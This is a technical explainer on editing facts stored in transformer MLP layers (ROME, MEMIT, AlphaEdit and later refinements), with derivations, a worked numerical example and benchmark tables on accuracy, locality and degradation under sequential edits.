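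W_new KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves

(W_new − W) C = Λkᵀ

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Since W_new k must equal v, Λ has to be

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the residual, the difference between the wanted value and the value the unedited matrix gives. The denominator is a single number.

The stored values V have dropped out, so the edit can be computed without them. The old keys affect the edit only through their covariance C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the layer produced as the model processed Wikipedia articles, using all tokens, not just names. Rescaling C doesn't change the edit, because the scale factor cancels between Λ and C⁻¹k. An entire edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

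The assumption that W starts as an optimum looks doubtful, since training minimises errors in predicting text and never involves a list of keys and values. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same update without this assumption, by minimising ‖W_new K − WK‖², the change in the matrix's outputs for the old keys, under the same constraint. The formula therefore limits disturbance even if the layer isn't an optimal memory, but the sampled keys must still represent the behaviour worth preserving.

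### A worked example

The calculation fits on a few lines for a matrix with two rows and two columns. Let

- W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which returns every key unchanged
- C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], so the first entry of the old keys is typically twice as large as the second
- k = (1, 1), the key of the fact to edit
- v = (1, 3), the wanted value

The unedited matrix gives Wk = (1, 1), so the residual is (0, 2). The other quantities follow:

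C⁻¹k = (1/4, 1) = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

change = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

The new matrix is [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]. It maps the key (1, 1) to (1, 0.4 + 2.6) = (1, 3), as required.

Any change (a, b) to the bottom row with a + b = 2 would have produced this value. The disturbance to the old keys is 4a² + b², because C weights the first entry four times as heavily as the second. The change (1, 1) gives a disturbance of 5, and (0, 2) gives 4. ROME's change, (0.4, 1.6), gives 3.2, the lowest possible.

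The formula puts most of the change in directions where the old keys are small. The output shifts by 0.4 for the key (1, 0) and by 1.6 for (0, 1). The formula therefore gives little protection to knowledge that depends on directions rare in the Wikipedia sample.

### MEMIT and the weight on old knowledge

ROME's constraint covers a single fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* replaces it with a sum of squared errors, so that one calculation can handle thousands. Let K and V now hold the keys and wanted values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those of the old ones. MEMIT minimises

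‖W_new K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W_new K − V‖²

Write W_new = W + Δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

If W was optimal for the old pairs, W K₀K₀ᵀ equals V₀K₀ᵀ and both terms cancel. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ and the matrix of residuals R = V − WK, the result is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody knows how many old pairs a layer holds, so MEMIT sets C₀ to λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. A sum over n keys equals n times their average, so λ takes the place of the number of old keys. Setting λ to 15,000, a typical value, is equivalent to assuming that the layer holds 15,000 ordinary keys, each weighted the same as one new fact.

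Because the new facts now compete with the old ones, an edit delivers only part of the wanted change. Take the 2×2 example again with C₀ = λC. For λ = 1,

C₀ + kkᵀ = [[5, 1], [1, 2]]

and the formula changes the bottom row by (0.22, 0.89). The second entry of the output rises from 1 to 2.11 instead of 3, which is 56% of the wanted change. With λ = 0.1, the edit delivers 93%.

| Method | Change to the bottom row | Output for k | Wanted change delivered | Disturbance to old keys |
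|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0.40, 1.60) | (1, 3.00) | 100% | 3.20 |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.1 | (0.37, 1.48) | (1, 2.85) | 93% | 2.74 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.22, 0.89) | (1, 2.11) | 56% | 0.99 |

All three changes point in the same direction and differ only in size. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by

q / (λ + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k

In the example, q is 1.25. In a real model, the average of q over the sampled keys equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. A λ of 15,000 is therefore much less extreme than it seems from the example, although it can still reduce an edit substantially. In tests on GPT-J, raising λ improved locality and fluency but reduced success and generalisation. The overall score was best with λ at about 10,000.

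### Ten thousand edits

The main test of scale in 2022 inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. MEMIT made the edits in one batch, while ROME made them one at a time. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer was the most probable.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
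| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, in sequence | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

Because zsRE tests locality on randomly chosen facts, MEMIT's locality score of 26.6 may not reflect all the damage. ROME clearly damaged the model. Its score was 0.9 because the model lost nearly all the unrelated facts it had known, and the edited model did worse than the unedited one even on the facts it was supposed to learn.

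This comparison changes several things at once. MEMIT used a soft constraint, one batch and six layers, whereas ROME used a hard constraint, 10,000 separate steps and one layer. Editing in sequence probably explains much of ROME's failure. ROME's C stays fixed throughout, so it protects the keys of ordinary text but gives no special protection to facts inserted earlier. MEMIT accounts for all the new keys together through KKᵀ. The same paper suggests that fine-tuning beat ROME at this scale because it optimised all the facts in one run.

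MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, which was faster than ROME (12.3 hours) but slower than fine-tuning (about half an hour) and MEND (98 seconds, not counting its earlier training). Most of MEMIT's time went into finding the target vectors one after another, and these searches could run in parallel.

The paper also tested two practical uses. One edit gave GPT-J the results of the November 2022 elections in the United States, scoring 100% for success and 94% for generalisation on CounterFact-style metrics. Another taught it which constellations 289 stars belong to, raising the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%.

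### One objective behind both methods

Gupta and colleagues separated the formulas used by ROME and MEMIT from the other differences between the methods. In their account, both methods preserve the outputs for old keys while memorising new pairs. ROME makes memorisation a strict condition, while MEMIT balances it against preservation. Spreading an edit over several layers is a separate procedure that could be used with either formula.

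They then compared the methods on 1,000 single CounterFact edits, all in one layer, using a more stable version of ROME. ROME and MEMIT scored 89.6 and 89.5 overall on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 each on GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Llama-2-7b. On Llama-2, ROME generalised better to paraphrases (96.7 against 91.7), while MEMIT had slightly better locality (82.8 against 80.8). This is the pattern to expect if MEMIT applies a smaller part of the same change.

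Gupta and colleagues also derived a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, which requires every new key to return its wanted value exactly:

Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

With one fact, this is ROME's formula. With many, it becomes unstable when some of the keys are nearly the same, because the matrix then needs very large weights to return different values for them. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues add a small number α, set to 0.1, to each diagonal entry of KᵀC⁻¹K. A standard matrix identity shows what this does:

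R(KᵀC⁻¹K + αI)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹ = RKᵀ(αC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The right-hand side is MEMIT's update with λ = α. Once stabilised, EMMET no longer satisfies its constraints exactly, and it differs from MEMIT only in the weight on old knowledge. As one would expect, the two performed very similarly in batches of up to 10,000 edits.

### Choosing the target and solving for the weights

Computing an edit thus requires choosing the target vector that the layer should output, then finding weights that produce it. The edit fails if the target vector doesn't make the model answer "Paris" in ordinary use, even when the weights produce that vector exactly. It also fails if λ stops the weights from reaching a good target. The long answers in masked diffusion models failed because of bad targets, and Park and Jo largely corrected this without changing the layers or the update rule.

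Protection against side effects is also split between the two steps. ROME uses the KL penalty to protect the subject's other properties when choosing the target, and C to protect other subjects when solving for the weights. MEMIT's stated loss for the target has no KL term, but the method limits how far the target can move. In GPT-J, the change to the residual stream can be at most three quarters the length of the original vector.

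Both problems can be solved in more than one way. AlphaEdit, for example, keeps MEMIT's targets but allows only weight changes that have almost no effect on the sampled old keys. Fine-tuning skips the target vector and adjusts the weights directly. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning at a well-chosen location outperforms the leading editing methods by large margins. Its method handled 100,000 edits and models with 72 billion parameters, ten times beyond earlier practice, without loss of general abilities. The closed-form update is fast and easy to analyse, but these results show that locate-then-edit can work without it.

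### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT edits a range of layers that causal tracing has identified, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It computes one target for the whole range and divides the work as follows:

1. Find a vector z for the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Starting with layer 3, measure the gap between z and the current state after layer 8.
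3. Divide the gap by the number of layers still to edit, which is six at the start, and use the result as the residual in the update formula.
4. Run the edited model again to get the new keys and the new gap, then repeat the last two steps for the next layer.

The aim is for each layer to contribute an equal share. The paper justifies this with earlier evidence that edits are more robust when weight changes are small.

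When MEMIT spreads a change over several layers, the choice of where to edit also affects how the weights change. The range of layers is the mask, but its last layer also determines where MEMIT optimises the target, and its length determines the size of each share. Comparing two ranges therefore also means comparing different targets and shares. In the 2022 tests on GPT-J, editing more layers improved success, generalisation and locality, while editing a range of late layers did considerably worse. These results support the choice of range together with MEMIT's targets and shares, but they don't isolate the effect of location.

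Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit of spreading depends on the model and the batch size. Editing a single layer worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama-2-7b. For larger batches, spreading improved the results in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

The two questions are even more closely linked in JEEP, a method Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*. They argue that causal tracing finds where a model recalls the old answer, but an edit must act where the model treats the old and new answers differently. They converted the internal states of LLaMA-7B into word probabilities for 10,000 prompts and found two such regions. Early layers make the old answer more prominent at the last subject token, and later layers raise its probability at the end of the prompt.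 JEEP edits both regions, with a separate target for each. The two sets of changes can interfere with each other, so JEEP coordinates the targets and adjusts how much each region changes.

### Criticism of even shares

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested each layer's share separately. They added it directly to that layer's MLP output, without changing the weights, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. In three models, the rise was close to 1 at the last layer of the range, below 0.7 at every other layer, and below 0.1 at the first. When they optimised a separate target for each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

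The test is somewhat unfair to spreading. In a range of five layers, the first layer's share is only a fifth of the full correction, and MEMIT doesn't rely on it to produce the answer alone. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the weights has an upper limit, which grows with the distance from the last layer. Part of this growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which multiplies the length of the residual by the number of layers between the edited layer and the last one, although a factor below 1 would be enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rising upper limit doesn't prove that the error rises.

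Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and optimises a target for each. They chose two layers after an experiment in which they edited the layers in order, optimising a new target each time. In Llama3-8B, the optimisation took 25 steps at the first layer, 11 at the second and less than one on average at the third, so the first two edits had already made nearly all of the necessary change.

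With 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's success on Llama3-8B from 65.7% to 99.6%, its generalisation from 64.7% to 94.1%, and its locality from 51.6% to 83.8%. It improved 86 of 96 scores across four editing methods, three models and two datasets, although the scores for the original methods came from an earlier paper instead of new runs. The gains were smaller where the original method already worked well.

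Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, explain more precisely what goes wrong. The residual stream carries an added vector upwards unchanged, but the attention and MLP layers on the way also react to it and add different outputs of their own. For a small change δ at layer l, the resulting change at the last layer L is approximately

change at L = J · δ

where the matrix J describes the combined effect of the layers in between. Even shares would work as intended only if J changed the length of δ and left its direction alone, and there is no reason to expect that. A weaker condition is enough for some progress, namely that the resulting change points less than 90 degrees away from the wanted direction.

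They measured the angle with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, the cosine was 0.34 for changes at layer 4, 0.41 at layer 5, 0.54 at layer 6 and 0.72 at layer 7. The changes at the earlier layers therefore help, but much of their effect goes in other directions.

Liu and colleagues propose reversing the order with a method called forward replay, which optimises the target at the first layer of the range. It then runs the rest of the network from this target and uses the resulting states at layers 5 to 8 as the targets for those layers. These targets are compatible because they come from the same run, whereas BLUE's two targets come from separate searches and may not be compatible. The extra run covers only four layers, so forward replay needs almost the same amount of computation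 as MEMIT, while BLUE doubles the computation needed to find targets.

The next table shows the percentage of the original gap at layer 8 that remained after each edit. The top row shows what would remain if every layer contributed exactly its share.

| Method | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 | After layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal equal shares | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
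| MEMIT | 96 | 91 | 83 | 69 | 36 |
| MEMIT without dividing the gap | 119 | 90 | 74 | 56 | 23 |
| Layer 8 only | – | – | – | – | 55 |
| Forward replay | 37 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

In MEMIT, the first two layers together closed only 9% of the gap, and the last layer accounted for about half of the total reduction. Setting each layer's edit to close the full remaining gap led to a smaller final error, but the edit at layer 4 first moved the state further from the target.

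Distorted directions are only part of the problem. Editing layer 8 alone involves no spreading, yet it still left 55% of the gap. This remaining gap must come from the update formula, which balances each new fact against the old keys and the other 1,999 edits.

Forward replay also gave better edits. In this table, accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the model, generating freely, produced the exact tokens of the new answer. Top-1 overlap again measures locality.

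| Method | CounterFact: accuracy | Paraphrases | Top-1 overlap | zsRE: accuracy | Paraphrases | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 80.5 | 67.2 | 59.0 | 43.3 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 45.3 |
| BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Forward replay | 99.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 75.6 |

These results undermine the original reason for equal shares. Forward replay closes 63% of the gap in the first layer it edits, yet its locality is better than MEMIT's on both datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that making most of the change in shallower layers may itself help locality, and they consider how best to divide the change among layers an open problem. Their one-layer comparison used only layer 8, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from more accurate targets and how much from moving most of the edit to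 layer 4.

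## Protecting other knowledge as edits accumulate

MEMIT and forward replay can insert thousands of facts in one calculation, but developers rarely have all their corrections at once. If they fix errors as users report them, they have to edit the same model repeatedly, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits changed. Edits that do no visible harm individually can ruin the model when they accumulate.

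### How small changes add up

Suppose each edit shifts a layer's output for some unrelated key by 1% of the output's length, too little to affect the answer. After 100 edits, the total shift is 100% if every shift points the same way. If the directions are random, the shifts partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so it is about 10% after 100 edits and about 100% after 10,000.

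The weights behave in the same way. The usual measure of the size of a change Δ is its Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two edits a and b,

‖Δ_a + Δ_b‖² = ‖Δ_a‖² + ‖Δ_b‖² + 2⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩

The overlap ⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. If it is positive, the edits push the same weights in the same direction and the total change is larger, while if it is negative, they partly undo each other. With no overlap, the total change still grows, but more slowly than with positive overlap.

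In their original form, ROME and MEMIT compute every edit as if it were the first, using a key covariance C estimated from the unedited model. Changes to lower layers alter the keys that reach higher layers, which makes this estimate less accurate.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long runs of edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. They drew four random sets of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no subject repeated, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. During each run they tested whether new edits worked, whether the model still gave the edited answers to earlier facts, and how well it did on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

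At first, nearly every ROME edit succeeded, but locality fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its skill at the four tasks. Somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, it abruptly lost almost all the earlier edits and failed at every task, and new edits stopped working. Constrained fine-tuning caused no such sudden failure, but the model retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time. With MEND, the model lost earlier edits almost immediately.

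When the model broke down, the edited layer's weights also jumped further from their original values. Gupta and colleagues traced each jump to a single edit, which they call a "disabling edit". When they applied each of these edits to a fresh model, it disabled the model immediately. On average, a disabling edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. ROME's sudden collapse therefore results from individual edits rather than accumulation. Some facts break the model whenever ROME edits them, and a longer run is more likely to include one.

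MEMIT's collapse does depend on accumulated edits. Over 2,000 single edits to GPT-J, it began after about 1,400, and the edits that triggered it were harmless when made first. Before that point, the model had forgotten just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME. GPT-J also kept its performance on the four tasks for longer with MEMIT, although GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases well before its collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that MEMIT is more robust because it spreads each edit over several layers. They attribute both kinds of forgetting to the edited layers drifting so far from their original weights that the other layers can no longer use their output.

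### Growing weights and how to limit them

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) extended such runs to 10,000 facts in batches of 100. In Llama3-8B, the norm of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and roughly doubled with AlphaEdit. The norm rose with every update.

With larger weights, the edited layers add longer vectors to the residual stream. The researchers calculated each layer's share of the total length of the vectors that all layers add. Layer 8's share was about 1% before editing, 7% after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and almost 40% after 10,000 MEMIT edits. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edited layers override the rest of the model, which helps the model give the new answers but leaves the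 layers that other tasks need with little influence.

They also found that the search for the target vector usually raises the new answer's probability too high. Unedited Llama3-8B assigns an average probability of 49% to facts it has learned. The new answer's average probability was 99% after an edit with EMMET, the batch version of ROME, and 77% after an edit with MEMIT.

Their method, ENCORE, changes MEMIT in two ways. It stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable token after every random prefix, which reduced the time per edit by 39% to 76% across the models and methods they tested. It also adds a penalty on the size of the weight change, λ_n‖W_new − W‖², to MEMIT's objective. The update then becomes

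Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ + λ_n I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λ_n I has the same effect as adding old keys spread evenly over all directions. It therefore gives some protection to directions that are rare in the Wikipedia sample, which C₀ alone leaves exposed.

The table shows CounterFact scores for Llama3-8B after all 10,000 edits. Fluency is low when the text is repetitive.

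| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

CounterFact's scores compare only two answers, so random guessing would score about 50. The norm penalty did the most to preserve the edits, but the text stayed repetitive until early stopping was added. With both, the model kept its performance on six general tasks throughout the run. On GPT-2 XL, ENCORE raised the overall score only from 74.2 to 74.6, and the norm penalty helped EMMET and AlphaEdit much less than it helped MEMIT.

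These gains are consistent with the explanation that large norms cause the damage, but they could also have another cause. A smaller weight change would alter the layer's outputs for other keys less, even if the edited layers didn't dominate the residual stream.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) tracks another property of the weights, how evenly the neurons' weight vectors are spread across directions. Editing failures consistently coincided with large fluctuations in this spread. The paper's method, SPHERE, uses a sparse projection to keep the spread stable. It improved editing performance on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 16.41% over the best earlier method.

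### Confining edits to unused directions

A penalty limits changes to old outputs but doesn't prevent them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for a sample of old keys unchanged.

Let K₀ contain the old keys as columns. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of the old keys' components along that direction. If it is zero, no old key has a component along that direction, so a weight change that acts only on that direction does not change any of the old outputs. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space.

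Put these directions into the columns of a matrix Û and define

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part of it that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Since the old keys have no such part, PK₀ = 0, and for any change Δ

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

AlphaEdit therefore needs no term for old knowledge in its objective. It minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K and V are the same as for MEMIT, and K_p holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. The last term keeps the outputs for those facts close to what they were. The middle one, a ridge term, keeps the change small. With R for the residuals, as before, the solution is

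ΔP = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a single fact with no earlier edits, this reduces to

ΔP = (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk + 1)

In the 2×2 example, W is the identity matrix and the edit must make the key k = (1, 1) return v = (1, 3), so the residual is (0, 2). Let (1, 0) be the protected direction. Then

P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

Pk = (0, 1)

kᵀPk = 1

Without the ridge term, the "+ 1" disappears from the denominator and the change is [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. The new matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 3]], maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. It still maps (1, 0) to (1, 0), whereas ROME's edit shifted that output by 0.4. With the ridge term, the change is half as large, so (1, 1) maps only to (1, 2), and the output for (1, 0) is still unchanged.

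However, the projection shifts the output for (0, 1) by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME, and the total disturbance to the old keys is 4 instead of 3.2, because the old keys in this example do use the direction (0, 1). The projection works well only when the old keys barely use the directions it leaves open. It cannot edit a fact whose key lies entirely in the protected directions, because Pk is then zero.

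### What the cut-off does

In a real layer, the exact null space is probably empty. Fang and colleagues sample keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the 6,400 entries in a GPT-2 XL key, so almost every direction is used at least a little. They note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01.

With a cut-off τ, the old outputs can change, but only within a limit:

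‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

This limit holds because the squared components of the old keys along any direction left open add up to at most τ. A higher cut-off gives edits more room but weakens the protection. The limit also rises with the size of the change, so growing weights can still do harm despite the projection. Eigenvalues depend on the lengths of a model's key vectors, so the same cut-off of 0.01 can be strict in one model and loose in another. The guarantee covers only knowledge that the Wikipedia sample represents.

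### AlphaEdit's results

The original tests made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
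| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

Fang and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.7% from adding the projection, which takes one line of code. Edit success improved greatly only on Llama3-8B, where MEMIT had done badly. In the two GPT models, the gains in locality mattered more. Llama3-8B also kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits, while earlier methods had lost nearly all of theirs by 2,000 edits.

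AlphaEdit still lowered locality by 8 to 22 percentage points compared with the unedited models. The proof covers only the sampled keys and assumes an exact null space, so this drop does not contradict it. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts use subjects chosen to resemble the edited one, so their keys may share the directions that the edit changes.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the tests with the published code. At 2,000 edits, the scores for success, paraphrases and locality closely matched the originals on all three models. For Llama3-8B on CounterFact, they were 99.3, 93.4 and 69.0. The scores for generated text did not match. Consistency with reference articles was 3.4 instead of 32.4, and much of the text was incoherent. A faulty generation function explained the problem for the unedited models, but the edited models still produced incoherent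 text after Suresh and Hariharan replaced the function. They could not tell whether the code or the edits caused the remaining incoherence.

They also tried five other models. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success, and on two small Llama 3.2 models, with 91.7% and 97.5%. It failed on Gemma-2-2B (45.3%) and Phi-3 (48.9%). Gemma-2 rescales the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to the matrix does not affect the stream in the way the method assumes. The Phi-3 result is weaker evidence about AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probabilities on a test prompt. A working language model should do better, which points to a fault in the set-up.

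The study then extended the runs to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of successful CounterFact edits.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but this would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after 5,000 more edits. They leave open whether the recovery is real. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit for 10,000 edits in batches of 100, which provides a partial check. Their success rate on Llama3-8B was 72.7%, close to Suresh and Hariharan's 69.4%, but on GPT-2 XL it was 88.6% rather than 48.5%. The decline of Llama3-8B by 10,000 edits is therefore well supported,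 but the collapse of all four models at 5,000 needs another test.

General abilities declined too, mostly in Llama3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, its score also dropped sharply on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The scores of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL changed less, but they had started much lower on several of the tests, which left less room to fall.

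### Keeping track of earlier edits

AlphaEdit's objective protects earlier edits as well as old knowledge, and this protection of earlier edits may contribute more to its success than the projection does. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) examines this question and proves that editing in sequence can be equivalent to making all the edits at once.

The equivalence comes from a property of least squares. Suppose the current matrix minimises the total error on all earlier edits plus a ridge penalty on its distance from the original weights. Any further change Δ then raises that total by exactly

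‖ΔK_p‖² + ‖Δ‖²

These match AlphaEdit's two extra terms, except that AlphaEdit also applies a projection. Adding the error on the new facts to these terms therefore gives the objective for the old and new edits together, and its solution is the one that a single large batch would have produced. In practice the match is only approximate, because the keys and targets for each new batch come from a model that has already changed. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* extends the result to a wider class of objectives and concludes that sequential editing can be stable without elaborate constraints if each update accounts for the earlier ones. This equivalence does not remove the limit on the number of edits, because even a single batch can contain more facts than a layer can hold.

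Protecting earlier edits makes later ones harder. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) combines both kinds of protection in one matrix:

D = K_pK_pᵀ + μD̄

The first part penalises changes along directions that earlier edits used. The second protects knowledge from the original training, with a strength set by μ. The paper also defines the editability of a new fact. Apart from a matrix that restricts the change to chosen directions, it is

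E = kᵀD⁻¹k / λ

where λ is the overall strength of the protection. For a single new fact, the update delivers a fraction E / (1 + E) of the wanted change, which has the same form as the fraction for MEMIT. Each earlier edit adds to D, so if λ stays fixed, E can only fall. It falls most for keys that resemble those of earlier edits. The method can adjust λ at each step, which makes room for new facts by weakening the protection of everything else.

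*More Edits, More Stable*, also from 2026, studies Lifelong Normalization, a component of several recent editors that uses information from past edits to calibrate each new update. The paper gives a theoretical explanation of why this makes updates more controlled and less likely to interfere with one another.

### Sparse targets

All of these methods except early stopping act on the step that solves for the weights. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, reduce the overlap between edits earlier, when choosing the target vectors.

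For a single fact, MEMIT's change to the weights is a column times a row, Δ_a = r_a g_aᵀ. The column r_a is the residual, and the row g_a depends only on the fact's key and the covariance of the old keys. The entry in row i and column j is therefore the i-th entry of r_a times the j-th entry of g_a. Multiplying the entries of two such changes and adding up the products gives

⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩ = (r_a · r_b)(g_a · g_b)

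If the residuals are perpendicular, r_a · r_b is zero and the two changes have no overlap, however similar the keys are.

Directly enforcing this would require optimising thousands of targets together, which takes too much memory. Chen and colleagues instead try to make each residual use as few entries as possible, so that two residuals are less likely to use the same ones. To MEMIT's loss for the target they add an ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the residual's entries:

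loss = MEMIT's loss + λ₁ Σ|r_i|

MEMIT already penalises the squared length of the residual, but this penalty pushes an entry towards zero more weakly as the entry shrinks. An ℓ1 penalty pushes with the same strength at any size, so it removes entries that contribute little. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest entries kept their size while the small ones shrank. The average size of r_a · r_b over 500,000 pairs of facts fell from 541 to 251, while the loss on the new answers rose slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0161.

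The next table shows results from inserting 2,000 facts into the same model. An edit again counts as accurate only if the model gives the exact new answer in free generation. KL divergence and top-1 overlap measure locality.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Paraphrases | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 92.3 | 70.4 | 2.23 | 41.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 91.6 | 69.8 | 2.65 | 38.2 |
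| | MEMIT, sparse targets | 99.9 | 71.7 | 0.65 | 70.0 |
| | AlphaEdit, sparse targets | 99.7 | 71.8 | 0.58 | 71.1 |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 79.5 | 73.5 | 3.97 | 36.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 78.8 | 72.8 | 4.35 | 33.0 |
| | MEMIT, sparse targets | 88.9 | 82.6 | 1.57 | 63.8 |
| | AlphaEdit, sparse targets | 92.2 | 84.1 | 1.81 | 63.4 |

Sparse targets improved every score in the table for both methods. But all 2,000 facts were edited in one batch, so the results don't show how well sparse targets work over a long sequence of edits. A single batch also has no earlier edits to protect, and in this setting AlphaEdit's projection by itself did slightly worse than MEMIT. This supports the view that AlphaEdit's advantage in sequences comes largely from accounting for earlier edits.

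The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Edit b shifts the output for fact a's key by r_b(g_b · k_a). Making r_b perpendicular to r_a makes that shift perpendicular to fact a's own correction, but no smaller. For an unrelated key, the total of perpendicular shifts grows with the square root of their number rather than in direct proportion to it, which delays the damage but does not prevent it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that zero overlap does not guarantee that other knowledge survives, and that two sparse residuals can still use the same entries.

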